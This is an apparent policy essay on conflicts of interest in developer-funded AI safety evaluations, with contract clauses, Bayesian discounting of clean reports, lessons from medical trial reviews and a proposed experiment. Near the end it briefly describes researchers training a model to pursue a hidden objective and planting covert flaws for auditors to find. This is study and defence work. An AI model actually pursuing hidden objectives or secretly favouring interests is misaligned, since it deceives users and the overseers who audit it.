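### Clauses to put in the contract

The clauses here use the severity scale from the invented hacking test, where level 3 means a working attack that a beginner could run. A lawyer would need to adapt them.

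- **Second recipient.** "The evaluator will send every level 3 finding to the developer's head of safety and, at the same time, to the board's safety committee. The committee will also receive the final report without redactions."
- **Deadlines for escalation.** "The evaluator will report a level 3 finding within 24 hours of reproducing it. The developer will reply in writing within five business days, and before any release, stating what it will do and who made the decision."
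- **Deadlines for publication.** "The developer has 15 business days to review the report. It may ask for up to 45 further days to fix a specific flaw. The evaluator may then publish, whatever the findings."
- **Redaction notes.** "The published report will mark each redaction and state the kind of information removed, the developer's reason, and whether any conclusion depends on it."
- **No penalty.** "The developer will not withhold payment, end access, bring a claim or refuse future work because of an adverse finding reported under this agreement."

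The second recipient must not depend on the launch for a bonus or a promotion. A small developer without a suitable board committee could name a government institute or an outside director instead. The two messages should go out together, because a recipient who hears only after the product team has finished investigating will get the product team's version.

The clause would be stronger if the committee had to publish its decision whenever it let a release go ahead despite an unresolved level 3 finding. Drug monitoring committees don't have to do this, which is one of the worst features of that system. The committee can leave out anything that might help an attacker.

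The first deadline starts when a tester reproduces a finding, rather than when they discover it, so that they have time to rule out a fluke. This could tempt an evaluator to delay repeating the test, but the dated log of unplanned discoveries should show whether that happened. Computer security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That is too long for a report on a new model, because people will have been using the model for most of that time. The evaluator can report on time that the safeguards failed, how often, and against what kind of attacker, and withhold only the prompt.

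The developer and evaluator should also announce the test when it starts, so that readers know to ask why if the publication deadline passes without a report. A redaction note can't alert them, because it appears only in a published report. Anthropic let METR make such an announcement for the review published in May. The duty to publish "whatever the findings" also applies to the evaluator, which might otherwise withhold a clean result that its donors would find uninteresting.

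The note for each redaction could be as short as this: "The developer removed one estimate of training efficiency because it says the estimate would help competitors. The estimate was the main evidence for our second conclusion." A developer could go further and let a second expert, bound to secrecy and with no stake in either party, read the full report and confirm that the stated reasons fit what the company removed. That would have been very useful in November, when most of METR's best evidence was missing and only METR and Anthropic could say whether it needed to be.

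The last clause is the hardest to enforce. A developer rarely has to punish an evaluator openly, because it can invite someone else next time and say that its needs have changed. A contract that covers several tests makes this harder, since the developer would have to explain ending it early. The contract can also require the developer to give its reason in writing and let the evaluator publish it.

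Developers have already accepted some of these terms. OpenAI has agreed to a second recipient for Transluce's findings, and both companies let evaluators describe the effect of redactions. The publication deadlines and the ban on penalties would be harder to get. An evaluator that several developers are competing to host is in a better position to ask for them than one with a single client.

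## How much to discount a report from a conflicted evaluator

Most people who rely on an AI evaluation had no say in its contract. They have to decide how far to believe a finished report, perhaps with the help of a disclosure form and some redaction notes. In medicine, Cochrane's review found favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. That ratio may not be the right discount for a developer-funded red-teaming report, because red-teaming differs from drug trials in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

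### Do the medical figures carry over?

Some pressures on AI evaluators are probably stronger than those on drug researchers. A cardiologist can work for a dozen companies and apply for public grants, while someone who tests frontier models has only a handful of possible clients and deals with the same ones at every launch. An evaluator who writes one unwelcome report could therefore lose several future testing jobs.

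AI evaluators also have more freedom to choose their methods. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) shows how such choices can matter, using two studies of Meta's platforms. An internal study of well-being counted benefits as statistically significant at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold. A collaboration on the 2020 US election used a stricter method, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who stopped using the platform, but the corrected p-value was 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The internal study's threshold would have counted that result as significant. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the election researchers did nothing wrong, but a company that can choose between two respectable rules has a lot of influence over its findings.

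Technology companies also control the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that these companies can test study designs privately, so even a preregistered study may use a design that the company expects to go well. An AI developer could similarly run an evaluator's usual tests before deciding whether to invite the evaluator. It could also choose among honest evaluators who disagree and keep inviting those whose methods seldom find much, which would produce mild reports even if the evaluators were unpaid.

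A red-teamer looks for faults, while a drug trial usually tests for a benefit, so the closest medical comparison is Cochrane's figure for harms, which is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship matters. Faults are also easier to check than an average benefit, because anyone with access to the model can repeat a jailbreak. A developer's influence should therefore mostly lead to faults being left out of a report rather than invented.

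Developers also gain from learning about faults early, since fixing a jailbreak before launch is cheaper than dealing with the consequences. This gives them a reason to want honest private reports, but much less reason to want honest public ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta staff members gave the US Congress to support allegations that the company had hidden research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the allegations are true, Meta knew about the risks and kept them from the public.

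Outsiders can retest a released model for far less than the cost of a drug trial, and an evaluator who expects a retest has a reason to be careful. But outsiders can't retest a model that its developer has withdrawn or uses only internally. Medical software has the same problem. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of programs that detect strokes on brain scans, notes that by the time a study is published, a newer version has often replaced the one studied.

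Some evaluators also benefit from alarm, so the average bias across all evaluators could be close to zero even if most reports overstated or understated the risks.

The direction of the medical finding probably carries over to evaluators who depend on the developer, so they will tend to report fewer serious faults than they otherwise would. There is no good reason to think the effect will be the same size.

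### Direct evidence from AI

Searches have found no study that compares red-team results by who paid for the test, so the size of any sponsorship effect in red-teaming is unknown.

The closest evidence is about how much detail developers publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored the coverage of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

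Part of this gap probably comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for each topic, so nearly all of those papers covered the topic in some depth, whereas developers got a zero for every topic they left out. The scores also measure detail rather than how favourable the findings were. The study excluded joint safety tests with AISI, METR and Apollo because those tests covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

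The study's interviews reveal more about motives. One person at a for-profit developer said companies left out environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Another said evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business metrics or were legally required. There were only ten interviews, but these are admissions against the developers' interests.

Two reviews of medical AI come closer to comparing results by funder. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled 15 studies of software that looks for broken bones, four of them funded by industry.

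| Measure | Industry-funded | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures the software caught | 94% (95% interval 89% to 97%) | 89% (82% to 94%) |
| People without a fracture whom it correctly cleared | 86% (83% to 90%) | 90% (87% to 93%) |

The software wasn't clearly more accurate in the funded studies, although a company could advertise the first row. It caught more fractures but also raised more false alarms, as it would if someone had set it to flag more scans. The intervals overlap in both rows.

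The stroke review found a pattern closer to the one in antipsychotic trials. Most of the research was independent, but the most favourable claims about the software's newer use, for blockages in medium-sized blood vessels, often came from manufacturer-sponsored work. Independent comparisons of rival products found generally similar performance.

Other studies count industry ties without comparing findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) found that large technology companies funded 10% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. It measured how often other researchers cited the papers, but not whether the papers' results favoured the funder.

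Some evidence links industry ties to the choice of topic. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 papers in leading journals and found recent industry ties for 49% of them, although only 20% mentioned any. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The companies may have steered researchers towards the first topic or funded people who already preferred it. The difference in topics between corporate and academic research can also be small. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones covered high-risk uses of AI such as medicine and finance.

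### What a clean report is worth

A reader who has no measurement of the bias can still calculate how much a given amount of it would matter, but every figure in the calculation is an assumption.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, so a model has a 30% chance of having one before any test. A careful evaluator reports 70% of the serious flaws and wrongly reports one in 5% of the sound models. The evaluator gives a clean report to 90 flawed models and 665 sound ones, so a model with a clean report has a 90 in 755 chance of a serious flaw, or about 12%. If a conflict of interest cuts the share of flaws reported to 50%, that chance rises to 150 in 815, or about 18%.

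| Evaluator | Flaws reported | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 5% | 12% | 86% |
| Leans mild | 50% | 5% | 18% | 81% |
| Leans towards alarm | 70% | 15% | 13% | 67% |

Even a clean report from the mild evaluator lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 30% to 18%. The bias of the evaluator who leans towards alarm mainly makes their reports of a flaw less reliable, because 105 of the 315 models they criticise are sound.

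A finding that goes against the evaluator's interest doesn't automatically deserve the extra weight people often give it. In the table, a reported flaw is slightly less convincing from the mild evaluator than from the careful one. But someone who is reluctant to upset a client will probably also raise fewer false alarms. If their false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, a flaw they report is 96% likely to be real.

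The same figures show why nobody should multiply by 1.27. The careful evaluator issues 755 clean reports. A conflicted evaluator with the same false alarm rate would have to miss 294 of the 300 flawed models to issue 1.27 times as many, or 959. The fall in the detection rate from 70% to 50% raises the number of clean reports only from 755 to 815, a risk ratio of 1.08. Someone who counted only clean reports could therefore mistake a serious loss of vigilance for a trivial sponsorship effect.

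The starting chance of a serious flaw matters at least as much as the evaluator's bias. If 5% of models have a serious flaw, the chance that a model has one after a clean report is about 2% with the careful evaluator and 3% with the mild one. If 60% do, the chances are about 32% and 44%. A reader who is unsure of the starting chance should try several values.

#### Five small losses

A conflict of interest can also do a lot of damage even if its effect at each stage of an evaluation is small. Suppose it causes evaluators to lose 10% of the remaining serious flaws at each of five stages: setting the scope, searching, grading, wording the report and escalating the findings. The decision-maker would then learn of only 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the serious flaws that would otherwise have been reported to them.

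For the careful evaluator, this means the decision-maker hears about 124 of the 300 flawed models instead of 210. When they hear of no problem, the chance of a serious flaw is 21%, higher than with the mild evaluator in the table. Completely fixing one stage would still leave a 34% cut.

The calculation assumes that every surviving flaw is equally likely to be lost at each stage. If the same tenth of flaws were the only ones at risk throughout, the total loss would be 10%. The true figure might be in between, since ambiguous flaws are easier both to grade down and to leave out of a summary.

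### How medical reviewers treat conflicted trials

Medical reviewers make similar judgments when they combine trials, but have done so inconsistently. Hróbjartsson's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* reports that only 46 of 151 Cochrane reviews stated how the trials were funded, and only 16 covered the researchers' conflicts. Among another 100 reviews, 32 included commercial funding in their ratings of bias.

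Two reviews of antidepressants show how much this choice can matter. The reviewers in one rated every industry trial as at high risk of bias and the evidence as very low in quality. The reviewers in the other found that industry funding made no substantial difference to response or dropout rates, although they had few independent trials to compare. They rated the evidence on several of the drugs as mostly of moderate certainty.

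#### The case against automatic downgrading

Sterne (2013) argues in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* that reviewers shouldn't mark down a well-run trial just because a company paid for it. Lima and colleagues make the same argument. For the flu drug Tamiflu, Sterne thinks the bias was in the combined estimate, which almost certainly left out negative trials, and marking down the published trials would not have recovered them.

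Sterne's other example is the Vioxx trial. All 13 principal authors worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, but their paper reported heart attacks five times as often on Vioxx as on naproxen (95% interval 1.7 to 14.5). They attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Readers who dismissed the trial because of its funding would have missed the warning, when they could have accepted the number and doubted only the explanation.

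Automatic downgrading would also weaken evaluators' incentive to guard against bias. If readers discounted every developer-funded AI report equally, an evaluator would gain no credibility with them by registering a plan or insisting on the right to publish.

Lundh and Hróbjartsson (2019) also quote the opposing view, that funding can bias a study through its conduct, its methods, its publication or several of these at once. Cochrane's review gives this view some support, because the standard quality checks didn't explain the gap between sponsored trials and others. A reader who finds no specific fault in a conflicted report should therefore still keep some doubt, but how much should depend on what the conflicted people could influence.

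#### How TACIT works

TACIT is based on roughly that idea. In the version that Hróbjartsson presented, reviewers follow four steps:

1. Identify the funders, sponsors and company employees with conflicts, and what each did in the trial.
2. Do the same for the main academic researchers.
3. Judge each stage separately: design, conduct, and analysis and reporting. A stage gets a "notable concern" if someone with an important conflict had an important role in it.
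4. Judge the trial as a whole.

A notable concern about conflicts of interest is a reason for reviewers to examine a trial more closely, but they still have to decide separately whether the trial is biased. If a company wrote the plan, they check whether the trial's question was fair. If it handled the analysis, they look for unreported results. If a company paid for a trial but had no role in a stage, there is no concern about that stage. This is consistent with the tentative finding by Nejstgaard and colleagues that a company's control over a trial matters more than its funding.

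Reviewers can then repeat their overall calculation without the trials that raised a concern, which is called a sensitivity analysis. If the result hardly changes, the conflicts probably don't matter much. Reviewers can also compare the trials that raised a concern directly with those that didn't.

Lundh, Boutron and colleagues explain in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* that the tool's developers consulted 20 experts and tested an early version on likely users. Some users wanted more guidance on what to do when information was missing. The tool asks reviewers to rate whether they had enough information to judge the conflicts. Cochrane encourages reviewers to use an unpublished version and send feedback.

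Meza, Núñez and colleagues, an outside team, tried TACIT on 17 trials of antipsychotics for autism. In *Notable concerns (and insufficient information disclosed) on COI of trials*, they found a notable concern in 14 trials and too little information in 14; some had both problems. For four trials, the conflicts did not appear in the main paper.

A warning that applies to 14 of 17 trials doesn't help much in choosing between them. Nearly every evaluator with access to an unreleased model would get the same overall warning, because the developer controls that access. The judgments about individual stages are more useful because evaluators differ a good deal in who sets their scope, grades their results and edits their conclusions.

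### A procedure for reading a report

Someone with an afternoon to spend on an AI evaluation could adapt TACIT as follows:

1. **Write down the decision and the claim it depends on.** A hospital choosing a chatbot and a regulator worried about bioweapons need different evidence from the same report. If nobody tested the relevant claim, the evaluator's conflicts don't matter, because the report provides no evidence either way.
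2. **Look for ties outside the report.** Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that public funding records covered only 14% of the years in which companies had funded them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found undisclosed links to for-profit companies for five of the 17 authors of an article on AI policy.
3. **Judge each stage separately**, using the table after this list. Record "unknown" if the report doesn't make clear who controlled a stage, and treat that as a reason to ask.
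4. **Separate findings from silence.** A jailbreak that others can reproduce needs little discount, whoever found it. A clean result needs more, especially if a conflicted person chose when to stop looking.
5. **Remove the evidence that the interested party supplied.** METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so a reader could ask whether the long-term trend in AI capabilities would support the conclusion without them.
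6. **Check whether the discount changes the decision.** Someone who would delay a launch if the chance of a serious flaw exceeded 15% should release at 12% and delay at 18%. Someone whose limit is 5% should delay in both cases, and doesn't need to settle how biased the evaluator was.

| Stage | Reason for concern | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer chose the harms, dates or access | What the evaluator asked for and didn't get |
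| Search | Someone with a conflict decided when to stop | Time, attempts and tools, and whether results were still changing |
| Grading | Graders knew whose model it was | Original grades and a sample of transcripts |
| Wording | Someone with a conflict edited the conclusions | The count behind each headline claim |
| Escalation and publication | The developer could delay, redact or block the findings | Redaction notes, and announced tests with no report |

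If the decision depends on the discount, getting a second evaluator is often a better use of time than thinking more about the first. Suppose two mild evaluators each report half of the serious flaws, and their misses are independent. Two clean reports would leave about an 11% chance of a flaw, slightly better than one clean report from the careful evaluator. If both use the same methods and miss the same flaws, the second report adds almost nothing.

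### An experiment to measure the effect

An experiment could replace these assumptions with measurements. Researchers would plant known flaws in some models but not others, then randomly assign all the models to evaluators working under different terms. Planting flaws is feasible. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, and three found the objective.

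The experiment could compare three sets of terms:

- The developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and decides afterwards whether to offer another contract.
- A central fund pays the same fee, and the developer has no say in future work.
- A company that sells protection against the planted flaws pays the same fee and decides on future work.

Every team would get the same time, tools and access. Each should test some models under each set of terms, so that the comparison doesn't just reflect differences in skill between teams. The 15 firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat allowed a similar comparison.

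Some models should have no planted flaws, so that the researchers can count false alarms. The flaws should vary in how obvious and how serious they are, since bias may mostly affect ambiguous cases. They need not be dangerous, and a model could reveal a fake password or secretly favour an invented brand. Judges who don't know the terms would record separately whether each team found the flaw, how it graded and described it, and whether it told the right person in time, to show at which stage flaws are missed, played down or not reported.

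Planting flaws also keeps the experiment to a manageable size. If evaluators report 70% of the flaws under one set of terms and 50% under another, about 93 planted flaws under each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing only the share of clean reports, 75.5% against 81.5%, would require about 735 tests under each for the same chance. Smaller effects would still be hard to detect. Detecting a drop of one tenth in the share of flaws reported, from 70% to 63%, would require about 710 planted flaws under each set of terms. These figures treat each flaw as independent, so an experiment with only a few teams would need more.

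The hardest part would be making the conflict realistic. Evaluators who know that researchers are studying their independence will act more independently than usual, and an imaginary contract may not tempt them, so a real developer would have to offer real future work. The evaluators could agree to join a study of evaluation methods without knowing which terms the researchers were comparing, and learn the full purpose afterwards. Developers may not want to take part in a study that could show their money biases results, so a government institute or a pooled fund might have to organise it.

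Existing reports could provide weaker evidence sooner. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and someone could do the same with evaluators who start or stop taking developers' money. Someone could also use Oostrom's method to compare what differently funded evaluators found in the same version of a model. But developers choose whom to invite, so these comparisons, unlike random assignment, would mix the effect of money with the effect of that choice.
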